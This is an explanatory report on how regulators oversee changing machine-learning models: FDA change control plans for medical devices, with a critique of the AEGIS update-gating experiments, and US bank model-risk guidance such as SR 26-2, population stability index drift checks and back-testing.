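Manufacturers can give the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to a device and the tests each change must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and once it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper and Congress put it into law in 2022, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The EU has a related rule on predetermined changes.

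The FDA followed with detailed guidance in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It issued a new version on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The new version (FDA, 2025) keeps the three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. It also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

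### The parts of a plan

The 2024 text illustrates the parts with hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care units that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

The first part of its plan, the description of modifications, states this change and the performance it must reach. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description must also state how often updates will come, whether software or people will make them, and whether every customer gets the same update or each hospital gets its own. The agency will consider plans for fully automatic updates, but regards them as more complex and suggests manufacturers set explicit limits on what the software may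 alter.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out the work in four stages:

- **Data management** covers how the manufacturer will collect new data, establish the correct answer for each case, and keep test data away from the people developing the model.
- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers the work, such as a set quantity of new data or a measured drift.
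- **Performance evaluation** covers the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks, all fixed in advance.
- **Update procedures** cover how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them, and how it monitors the device afterwards. The FDA's list of questions for this stage includes whether the manufacturer has criteria for a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version.

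In the intensive care example, the retrained model must produce significantly fewer false alarms, while its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the original detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer needs good statistical evidence that the new version detects at least 88%. If the new version meets both requirements, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, files the records and releases it without asking the FDA again.

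If the update fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and hold the change back. However, if the cause of the failure lies outside the plan, the manufacturer may test again. Retesting is sensible when, say, a corrupted file spoiled the first test, but each extra attempt gives a poor update another chance to pass by luck.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients. It also has to cover how the changes affect each other and their combined effect, since updates that are harmless on their own may cause harm together.

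This approach requires manufacturers to design tests for versions that do not yet exist, and Ropes & Gray doubts whether the upfront work will make updates faster. The firm also expects that the FDA's habit of settling hard questions in individual consultations could lead to inconsistent advice and discourage some companies from proposing plans.

### Changes that still need a new submission

A plan cannot change what a device is for. Changes must stay within its intended use, and nearly always within its indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients. The FDA allows a few exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device. Its hypothetical cases show where the limits lie:

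| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms after retraining | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis | Use on more phones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator advice | Better settings for a group with little earlier data | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |
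| Feeding tube check on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the intensive care case, the retrained model turns out to predict problems before they start. This is an improvement, but the plan includes no method for testing such predictions, so there is no agreed standard for acceptable performance. The ventilator case is stricter still. The FDA had authorised the change, but the plan does not cover it, solely because the manufacturer could not follow the agreed method.

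Guidance documents do not bind manufacturers, but an authorised plan has legal force. A device that departs from its plan would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under US law. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA can then seize products or seek an injunction. Minor changes that would never have needed a submission stay outside this system, and the manufacturer just documents them.

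### How small permitted losses add up

Pass marks usually allow a new version to be slightly worse than the old one, because two equally good models rarely get identical scores. These allowances add up if engineers compare each version only with its predecessor, as in the earlier example of fifty small losses. Suppose a device detects 80% of cases, and each update may be up to 1.5 percentage points worse than the version it replaces. The first update could detect 78.5% and the tenth only 65%, even though every update passed. Jean Feng and colleagues call this decline "bio-creep".

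Now suppose that every update must stay within 1.5 points of the original 80%. No version can then score below 78.5%, whether it is the second or the fiftieth. With P₀ for the original's performance, Pₖ for the performance of update k, and δ for the permitted loss, the two rules are:

- **Moving reference:** Pₖ ≥ Pₖ₋₁ − δ, which allows a total loss of k × δ.
- **Fixed baseline:** Pₖ ≥ P₀ − δ, which allows a total loss of δ.

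The cap applies to measured performance, so the true loss can be somewhat larger if a version was lucky in its test.

A fixed baseline also doesn't protect improvements. If the device had improved to 86%, one bad update could lower it to 78.5% and still pass. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This rules out the sudden drop, but five successive updates that each lose 1.5 points could still pass and lower the device from 86% to 78.5%.

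US law applies similar reasoning to comparisons between products. A competitor that seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with an updated device must use the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, losses in performance permitted for one company could become the next company's starting point. The updated version can serve as the device for comparison, or predicate, only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

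### A gate with four decisions and an alarm

The guidance leaves the numbers to the manufacturer. *AEGIS* is an attempt by Afdideh and colleagues, mainly at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, to turn such a plan into software. They tried it on two tasks, predicting sepsis and outlining brain tumours on scans.

For the sepsis task they used public records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital. They set aside 4,067 patients as a fixed test set and trained the first model on 8,134 others. The software then added further patients to the training data one batch at a time, retraining the model after each batch and testing it on the fixed set. The first model's sensitivity of 0.723 was the baseline.

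The gate checks each new model in a fixed order and stops at the first condition that applies:

| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| 2 | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the baseline | Clinical review |
| 3 | Moderate drift in the new data, or concerns about fairness or explainability | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
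| 4 | None of the above | Approve |

The software also tests the version already in use on the newest batch of patients. A separate alarm goes off if that version's sensitivity on the batch falls below 0.65, if it is clearly worse on the batch than on the fixed test set (by 0.02 to 0.03), or if the batch shows extreme drift.

It makes sense to assess a proposed update separately from monitoring the current version, because rejecting the update does not mean that patients are safe with the current version. The worst outcome is that the update is rejected while monitoring shows a problem with the current version, which leaves nothing to replace it with. The manufacturer then has to do more than return to an earlier version.

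The thresholds are illustrative. The floor of 0.65, for example, comes from published reviews of the simpler warning scores that hospitals already use. A real manufacturer would have to derive each threshold from an analysis of how a wrong output could harm patients.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

To measure data drift, AEGIS compares the new batch with earlier patients on 34 inputs, using the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value x of an input, let F(x) be the share of earlier patients at or below x, and G(x) the share of new patients at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

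D = max |F(x) − G(x)|, over all values of x

Suppose 40% of earlier patients had a heart rate of 80 or less, compared with 25% of new patients, and the gap is smaller at every other heart rate. Then D = 0.15. D ranges from 0, when the two groups have identical distributions, to 1, when they do not overlap.

Chance alone produces some gap, so the test asks whether D is larger than chance would plausibly explain. With n earlier and m new patients, the gap is significant at level α when, approximately,

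D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

Running 34 tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce frequent false alarms, so AEGIS applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides that level by the number of tests. At the corrected level of 0.05/34, and with a very large group of earlier patients, a gap must be about 0.19 to count as drift in a batch of 100, but only about 0.085 in a batch of 500. The gap in the heart rate example would therefore count as drift only in the larger batch.

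The drift score is the share of the 34 inputs with a significant gap. A score from 0.30 to 0.70 counts as moderate drift and leads to conditional approval, while a score above 0.90 sets off the alarm. Scores between 0.70 and 0.90 do neither, which Afdideh and colleagues describe as a deliberate buffer to stop the output switching back and forth between the two responses. Oddly, this means the new model gets extra monitoring if 14 inputs have shifted, but full approval with no drift alarm if 27 have shifted and its other results are fine.

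They also tested the score on real differences between two hospitals. They drew 100 batches of each size from the original hospital and 100 from another:

| Patients per batch | Average drift score, other hospital | Batches reaching 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% |

None of the 100 batches from the original hospital reached 0.30, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a false alarm rate of a few per cent. The comparison between the hospitals is the best evidence for the drift detector because nobody designed the difference between them to trigger it.

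The table also shows a weakness in the score, which rose from 0.04 to 0.54 as the batches grew, even though the difference between the hospitals stayed the same. The score measures how strong the evidence of drift is, not how large the drift is, so a small clinic would need a larger drift than a large hospital to reach a threshold of 0.30. Even with 1,000 patients, a complete move to another hospital scored well below the alarm level of 0.90.

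The test examines one input at a time, so it misses changes in how inputs relate to each other. Like any monitor that tracks only inputs, it also cannot detect concept drift. AEGIS can detect concept drift only indirectly, when the version in use performs worse on a new batch, and measuring that performance requires outcome labels. The design assumes that experts have already reviewed the labels in every batch, but Afdideh and colleagues did not measure the staff time needed for this review or any other part of the system.

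### Iterations 7 and 8

The first five iterations after the initial model used ordinary batches from the same hospital, and nothing went wrong. The researchers then engineered the other batches to produce each type of decision.

| Iteration | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial model | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0 | Approve |
| 1–5 | Same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0 | Approve |
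| 6 | Half from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Same hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Same hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

At iteration 7, the new batch was clean, but the other hospital's patients from iteration 6 were still in the training data. The model's sensitivity was 0.702, well above the floor of 0.65, so a gate with only a floor would have approved it. The model failed the comparison with the baseline because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the baseline of 0.723, more than the permitted 0.015.

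This is how a fixed baseline should work, but the evidence of a real decline is weak. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have sepsis. If sepsis was as common in the test set as in the first training data (8.8%), about 360 test patients had it, and the difference in sensitivity amounts to seven or eight patients. When Afdideh and colleagues redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times, the gate's decision was the same in only 59% of the draws.

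The model also ranked patients by risk as well as the baseline did, with the same AUROC of 0.922. Specificity had risen while sensitivity fell, which suggests that retraining had mainly moved the cut-off between "sepsis" and "no sepsis". If so, the reviewers could adjust the cut-off and keep the model. The same pattern was far more extreme at iteration 10. The model missed more than half the sepsis cases, but its AUROC was still 0.912, so a gate that checked only the AUROC would have let it through.

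For real use, Afdideh and colleagues recommend a stricter test that allows for chance. An update passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference between the new model and the baseline is no lower than −δ. With δ at 0.015, even an update that scored exactly the same as the baseline would need roughly 3,400 sepsis cases to pass, or about 39,000 patients at the same sepsis rate. Comparing both models' answers patient by patient would reduce that number, but a small manufacturer might still have to accept a wider margin.

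At iteration 8, the researchers multiplied all 34 monitored inputs for 100 patients by five, then shifted them further. Every input showed drift, the version in use failed on the batch, and the alarm went off. The new model still received approval at the same iteration, because its score came from the undistorted test set and the 100 distorted records, only 0.5% of its training data, barely affected it.

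In this instance, an alarm does not strengthen the case for releasing the new model, contrary to what Afdideh and colleagues argue. The new model had learned almost nothing from the patients whose data were distorted, and its approval is not evidence of how it would perform on them. If values in a real hospital suddenly became five times too high, the most likely cause would be a fault in a device or a data feed, and the remedy would be to fix that fault.

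The approval is also hard to reconcile with the gate's rules. A sensitivity of 0.697 is 0.026 below the baseline, a larger drop than the one that triggered clinical review of iteration 7. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler version of their gate would have sent this model to review too. They attribute the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" in the full system, but do not explain it in the article's main text. A manufacturer that copied the gate would need to know when this exception applies, because it overrides the protection against accumulated loss.

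Rejecting a model also leaves its training data in place. In this experiment, every batch was added to the training data whether or not the model passed the gate. After iteration 10, about half of the 48,994 records were corrupted, and an eleventh model would have been trained on them.

The sepsis experiment shows that the gate's rules can produce each of the intended outputs. It is not evidence that the rules would catch the problems a real device meets, because the researchers designed the test problems to fit the rules. The sepsis model is also unusable, because it draws on data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, and one of its most influential inputs is the length of that stay, which nobody knows in advance.

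### A moving reference on real scans

The brain tumour task gives a more natural example of accumulated loss. Afdideh and colleagues scored each model by how well its outline of the tumour overlapped with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The fixed test set contained 200 patients who had already been treated. The gate could only approve or reject a model here, and a new model had to do better than the last approved one.

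As the researchers added scans of similar patients to the training data, the score rose to 0.726 by iteration 6, when those scans ran out. They then began adding scans of patients who had not yet had surgery. The score rose again, to 0.742 at iteration 7, then fell in four of the next five iterations. The gate rejected all five later models.

They then recalculated the decisions with a permitted loss of 0.019, using both kinds of reference:

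| Iteration | Score | Loss from 0.742 | Decision, reference fixed at 0.742 | Change from previous version | Decision, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.723 | 0.019 | Approve | −0.019 | Approve |
| 9 | 0.714 | 0.028 | Reject | −0.009 | Approve |
| 10 | 0.706 | 0.036 | Reject | −0.008 | Approve |
| 11 | 0.707 | 0.035 | Reject | +0.001 | Approve |
| 12 | 0.698 | 0.044 | Reject | −0.009 | Approve |

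With the moving reference, all five models pass, although their total loss is more than twice the loss permitted for a single update. The absolute floor of 0.676 would not have stopped any of them. Changing the permitted loss by 0.001, to 0.018, makes iteration 8 fail. The reference then stays at 0.742 and the later models fail too, so none of the five reaches patients.

Afdideh and colleagues take the rejections as proof that the models got worse. The steady downward trend supports this, but the individual steps could be due to chance, because scores varied so much between patients that an average over 200 of them has a standard error of about 0.022. A gate that requires each model to beat the best score so far can also keep rejecting models of equal quality after one lucky result.

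While the score on the fixed test set fell, the score on the incoming scans rose from 0.892 at iteration 7 to 0.931 at iteration 11. The models were getting better at the new type of patient and worse at the original type. A fixed test set catches updates that perform worse on the types of patient it contains, which is right if the device is still for them. But if a hospital's patients have changed, the same test can block an update that its current patients need. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that results reflect current patients. One way to do this without losing the baseline is to run the original model on the new test set as well, and compare every update with that result.

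### Declines that incident reports miss

A device can also get worse without an update, when there is no new version to review. The FDA's main public record of problems with devices in use is MAUDE, a database of adverse events (individual deaths, injuries and malfunctions). Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 reports about 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. According to Afdideh and colleagues, that review found the system "insufficient for properly assessing the safety and effectiveness" of such devices, because neither data drift nor concept drift counts as an adverse event.

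The figures from iteration 7 show why. Among 1,000 patients with sepsis, a model with a sensitivity of 0.723 misses 277, and one with a sensitivity of 0.702 misses 298. Doctors might report some of those misses, but no report could identify which 21 patients the older model would have caught. The decline is visible only in the rate, which cannot be calculated from incident reports alone because they do not include the number of patients the device assessed. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device still works as well as it did.

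Babic and colleagues recommended that manufacturers report every quarter on drift and on the stability of their devices' performance. The guidance on change control plans partly meets this recommendation. The FDA expects manufacturers with a plan to monitor safety and performance as they release updates, and asks how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events. By law, it can also require them to give notice when a device does not function as intended under its plan. Baumhardt notes that the 2024 text replaced the draft's "real-world monitoring" with "post-market surveillance plans and procedures", and reads this as a move towards more formal monitoring.

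However, these expectations apply only if a manufacturer proposes a plan, even though the performance of a device with a locked model and no plan can decline just as much when patients or medical practice change.

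## Bank credit models: independent validation and drift monitoring

US banking regulators have expected banks since 2011 to validate their important models and monitor them for as long as they are in use, even if nobody updates them. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces this expectation to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on complex risk models that underestimated how many losses would arrive together, and few people inside the banks had the independence to object. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7 in April 2011. In April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and looser.

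Lanzolla and colleagues describe how banks do this work. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed senior staff at seven organisations, including Barclays, Lloyds, Danske Bank and the stock exchange company Nasdaq, and compared recurring themes with documents from more than 40 other financial institutions. Their article does not name the banks in its lending examples or give figures for errors or losses, so it is better evidence of how banks organise oversight than of how well that oversight works.

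### From inventory to retirement

A large bank might want a model to predict whether an applicant for a personal loan will default within 12 months. US guidance does not specify which posts should hold a veto over such a model. The table shows one way to assign vetoes, based partly on arrangements that Lanzolla and colleagues found at different banks.

| Step | What happens | Who can block the model |
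|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The model's owner registers its purpose, data, version and known limits | The keeper of the inventory, if the entry is incomplete |
| Risk tier | A committee rates the model as high, medium or low risk | The committee |
| Independent validation | Specialists who did not build the model test it | The validators |
| Approval | Business and risk managers accept the remaining risk | Either manager |
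| Monitoring | Staff compare results with limits set in advance | The risk manager, who can restrict or suspend it |
| Change | Developers propose a new version | The people named in the rules for that tier |
| Retirement | A replacement takes over | Owners of other systems that still need the old model's output, who can delay the switch |

The inventory is a register of every model in development or use. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), a good inventory contains enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. The combined risk matters because banks reuse model outputs. If a bank also uses the predicted chance of default to set the interest rate and the reserve for bad loans, an error in the prediction affects both.

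A model's risk tier determines how much scrutiny it gets. SR 26-2 starts from materiality, which depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A model that decides on $10 billion of loans is clearly material. If a model only forecasts queues at branches, the bank might just keep it on the list and check that nobody has started using it for something more important. One global bank in the interviews rated each use of AI by its effect on customers, its regulatory impact, the sensitivity of the data and the type of model. The bank's committee then recorded which controls were mandatory and who could approve changes.

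Validators examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and review how the bank will monitor it. SR 26-2 calls the wider principle "effective challenge". The people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

At one bank, the developers of a model for raising credit limits first document it in a model card. The card covers the completeness and age of the training data, the plan for detecting drift, tests for bias against particular groups, and an analysis of customers near the line between "no increase" and "increase". An early credit-limit model at a bank in the study changed its decisions unexpectedly after small changes in the inputs, so two nearly identical customers could have received different answers. An independent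 model-risk unit reviews the card with help from credit and regulatory experts, and internal audit later checks that everyone followed the procedure.

Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model earlier if it limits the use or watches the results more closely. A validator's power to block a model therefore depends on the bank's own rules about who can decide that a need is urgent.

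The global bank made its rules hard to evade by building them into its loan approval software and procedures. Relationship managers, who handle business clients, could not skip a validation step or a review after launch. An exception needed explicit sign-off from both the business and risk sides. This stopped a manager from quietly using an unapproved model for a loan, but managers from the two sides could still agree on a bad exception.

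The record of who may approve which later changes resembles a medical device manufacturer's predetermined change control plan, except that the bank writes the rules itself and no regulator authorises them. Retiring a model also needs some care, because if the pricing system still reads the old model's output when the bank switches the model off, the pricing system fails or falls back on outdated numbers. An inventory that records such dependencies lets the bank find them before the switch-off.

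### A trial on 100 client files

One bank tested each new lending model for medium-sized companies on real clients before using it. The risk team ran the model on 100 clients already on file, and relationship managers compared its lending recommendations with the decisions they would have made. Where the two differed, the model team investigated whether the model had picked up something the managers had missed or was overfitting (had learned quirks of its training data that would not recur). The bank approved the model only once agreement was acceptable and the team understood the remaining differences. It repeated these sample reviews periodically after launch.

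The trial is inexpensive and can reveal gross errors without waiting a year for defaults, but a sample of 100 files can miss errors that affect few clients. If a model badly misjudged 2% of clients, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If it badly misjudged 0.5%, the sample would include none of them about 61% of the time. A bank could improve its chances of finding such errors by deliberately including unusual clients and those close to the decision threshold.

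Agreement with experts also does not guarantee accuracy. If lending to restaurants has become riskier over the past five years and neither the managers nor the model account for this, their assessments can agree and still be wrong. The files came from existing clients, so they provide little evidence about the kinds of company the bank has turned away.

### The population stability index

After launch, a common monthly check is the population stability index (PSI). It measures how far applicants have moved between bands of the model's score since the baseline:

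PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that when the model was approved, 50% of applicants fell in the low-risk band, 30% in the medium band and 20% in the high-risk band. A year later the shares were 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new/old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
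| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.063** |

No band can reduce the total. When a share falls, the difference and the logarithm are both negative, so their product is positive. The PSI is zero only if every share is unchanged.

Banks customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and regard anything above 0.25 as a major shift that may require a new model. Some use 0.2 as the upper limit, the rule of thumb that Solozobov criticises. The shift in the table counts as stable. If the high-risk band had doubled to 40% and the low-risk band had shrunk to 30%, the PSI would be 0.24, which is a major shift if the limit is 0.2 but not if it is 0.25.

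The cut-offs also don't correspond to any fixed financial loss. Suppose 1% of low-risk borrowers default, 4% of medium-risk borrowers and 10% of high-risk borrowers, and the bank lends to all of them. The "stable" shift to 40/30/30 raises the overall default rate from 3.7% at approval to 4.6%, so losses rise by about a quarter. The model's predictions for each band are still accurate, but the bank may be lending to more high-risk borrowers than it intended.

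Small samples cause false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI averages about (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bands, n the number of applications in the baseline and m the number in the new month. With ten bands, a very large baseline and 100 new applications, that average is 0.09, and chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 in roughly a third of months. With 10,000 new applications, the average is 0.0009, and a reading of 0.063 would almost certainly reflect a real change. Unlike the drift score in the AEGIS sepsis experiment, which kept rising as batches grew, the PSI settles in large samples near a fixed value that measures the size of the shift.

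### Defaults double and the index stays at zero

Now suppose the shares stay at 50/30/20 while a recession doubles the default rate in each band, to 2%, 8% and 20%. The overall rate rises from 3.7% to 7.4%. Every difference in the PSI formula is zero, so the index is zero and does not detect this concept drift.

A bank that tracked only how well the model ranked its borrowers would also miss it. High-risk borrowers still default more often than low-risk ones, and the AUROC calculated from the three bands would rise slightly, from 0.74 to 0.75. Lenders need to know the level of risk as well as the ranking, because the level determines the interest rate and the reserve.

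Back-testing detects the change by comparing the bank's predictions for a past group of loans with what happened. For 5,000 loans with an average predicted default rate of 3.7%, the bank should expect 185 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, the count would fall between about 159 and 211 in 95% of such groups, so 370 defaults would leave no doubt that the predictions were too low. Defaults are correlated because borrowers share an economy, so a careful bank allows a wider range before concluding that the model's structure is at fault. The bank needs to correct the bad predictions whether or not the structure is at fault.

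The drawback is that outcome labels here take 12 months to arrive. Banks can look at earlier signs, such as the share of new borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. An early missed payment is an imperfect label, because many people who miss one payment catch up.

A challenger model can shorten the wait. It scores the same applications as the model in use, usually without affecting decisions, much as version 1 of the sepsis model kept running silently at four health systems. Suppose the bank trains a challenger on its most recent loans, and it predicts defaults of 6% where the current model predicts 3.7%. Validators can see that gap on the day the applications arrive. It does not show which model is right, but it gives them a reason to look at recent arrears. A challenger trained on the same older data as the current model would probably make the same mistake, and there would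 be no gap to notice.

Comparing a challenger model with the current one on past loans is hard because the bank only knows whether the people it accepted repaid. The challenger might be much better at finding good borrowers among those the current model refuses, but the bank could not prove it from its records. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the current model would refuse, accepting extra defaults to learn how this group repays.

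When a back-test fails, rollback rarely helps, because an older version was usually trained on even older data. SR 26-2 mentions adjustment, redevelopment and overlays. An overlay is a correction staff apply to the model's output, such as doubling every predicted default rate until a new model is ready. It is quick, and in the example it would be exactly right, but in practice a recession harms some borrowers much more than others, so a uniform overlay would overcharge the safer ones.

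### Alerts that get lost between teams

A model can pass all these tests and still fail to protect the bank. At a global bank that used AI to detect fraud, executives told Lanzolla and colleagues that the main problem was how people handled the alerts, not wrong predictions. Fraud analysts, fraud-operations staff, data scientists and customer-service teams all used the same alert system. Some alerts went to the wrong team or to two teams at once, and others stayed open because it was unclear who was responsible for the next step. Customer-service staff sometimes called clients about alerts that the fraud team had not yet checked, while serious cases waited because the escalation rules were unclear.

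The bank mapped the path of an alert and gave each decision to one group. Analysts got clearer authority to close weak alerts, fraud operations concentrated on escalating confirmed cases, and customer service contacted clients only after a fraud review found it necessary. The bank also set standard rules for when to suppress, investigate or escalate an alert. Lanzolla and colleagues report fewer delays and fewer misdirected cases but give no numbers. To find such problems through monitoring, a bank would have to measure how long alerts wait and how many have no owner, neither of which is measured by testing the model.

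A further problem for Nasdaq's market surveillance is the number of alerts. Its AI systems look for signs of manipulation, such as unusual prices or trading volumes, and can generate hundreds of high-risk alerts per second. At 200 per second, a trading day of six and a half hours would produce about 4.7 million. No team could investigate that many, so either the rate must be a peak or software must group and filter the alerts before people see them. Lanzolla and colleagues acknowledge that surges can overwhelm the staff.

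Compliance officers, data scientists and market experts review flagged trades and record why they judged each case to be manipulation or legitimate. Committees take over when several traders may be acting together. Developers then use the conclusions to adjust the system's thresholds and features, so the investigators' judgments serve as outcome labels. If investigators wrongly dismiss a new form of manipulation, the next adjustment may make the system less likely to flag it. Some traders also deliberately shape their orders to look compliant. Nasdaq records each alert, the supporting data, the human decision and any resulting change to the model, so that a later review can trace and reverse such an error. Its periodic reviews cover missed cases as well as false alarms.

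### The 2026 guidance

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, issued SR 26-2 together on April 17, 2026. The OCC's name for it is Bulletin 2026-13. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, gives the main differences:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
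|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | A broad range of quantitative methods | Complex methods only; no simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart |
| Back-testing and benchmarking | Specific procedures | Brief mentions |
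| Boards and internal audit | Listed duties and a yearly policy review | General principles |
| Generative and agentic AI | No explicit exclusion | Outside its scope |

The old size limit is less certain than the table suggests. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, finds no asset threshold in the 2011 text, and the $1 billion figure probably dates from 2017, when the FDIC adopted the guidance. Smaller banks with many complex models may still find the new text relevant.

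The new approach is risk-based, so a bank can focus mostly on the models that could do the most harm. Orrick reports that the industry and the OCC thought examiners and banks had applied the old text too rigidly, especially at community banks. Validating a trivial model on a fixed yearly schedule takes up the time of specialists who could be testing an important one.

The weaker language on independence carries more risk. Validators who report to the head of lending may hesitate to block a model that would increase lending, even if their method is rigorous. SR 26-2 still calls for objectivity and mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators, but it lets the bank decide how much separation is enough.

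SR 26-2 is also not enforceable in itself. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC says that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to comply. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A regulator that wants to intervene therefore has to connect the missing validation to such a violation or practice, which is easier after losses have occurred than before.

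### Leaving out generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers most machine-learning credit models. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own, such as starting a payment) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

There is a reasonable case for this. According to Stanley (2026) in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, regulators think the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. The older methods also suit generative AI poorly. A back-test needs a prediction that later turns out right or wrong, and a PSI needs scores to sort into bands, but an assistant that summarises a loan application produces neither. Even the critical American Banker article accepts that rigid use of SR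 11-7 on language models was creating uncertainty and slowing careful deployment.

It objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 had led banks to name an owner and a validator for each model and to set limits on its performance. When several agents each act on the previous one's output, an error can pass through all of them with nobody clearly responsible. Stanley likewise argues that banks must still deal with the risks.

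The exclusion also leaves a gap where a language model feeds an ordinary credit model. Suppose a language model reads applicants' bank statements and passes their income to a default model. SR 26-2 covers only the default model. If the provider updates the language model and it begins to count transfers between a person's own accounts as income, the default model will receive inflated incomes and approve loans it should refuse. A thorough validator would test the two models together, but the guidance does not explicitly call for this. Because language models change quickly, there may be good reason to keep detailed rules about them out of a long-lasting document, but they also need more frequent monitoring.

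In April, the agencies promised to request information from banks about their use of AI. In mid-May, Orrick (2026) still described the request as a plan. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that by early July the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches, which let a bank shut a system down. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous ones.

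State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, moved faster, at least in publishing guidance. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal exclusion (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

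On November 4 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, a usage that comes from a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) says the framework is meant mostly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 omits. The framework ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. A simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 would not count such an agent as a model if it ran on fixed rules.

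According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also covers systems that change. A bank may reassess a system after any material change, and may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast the system changes and whether a vendor updates it continuously. It may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Nearly all of the framework describes what a bank "may" do, because it creates no requirements or supervisory expectations. It gives examiners better questions to ask, but banks can still disagree with them about what counts as an adequate answer. Only the OCC issued the framework, so it does not commit the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

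### Models that recalibrate themselves

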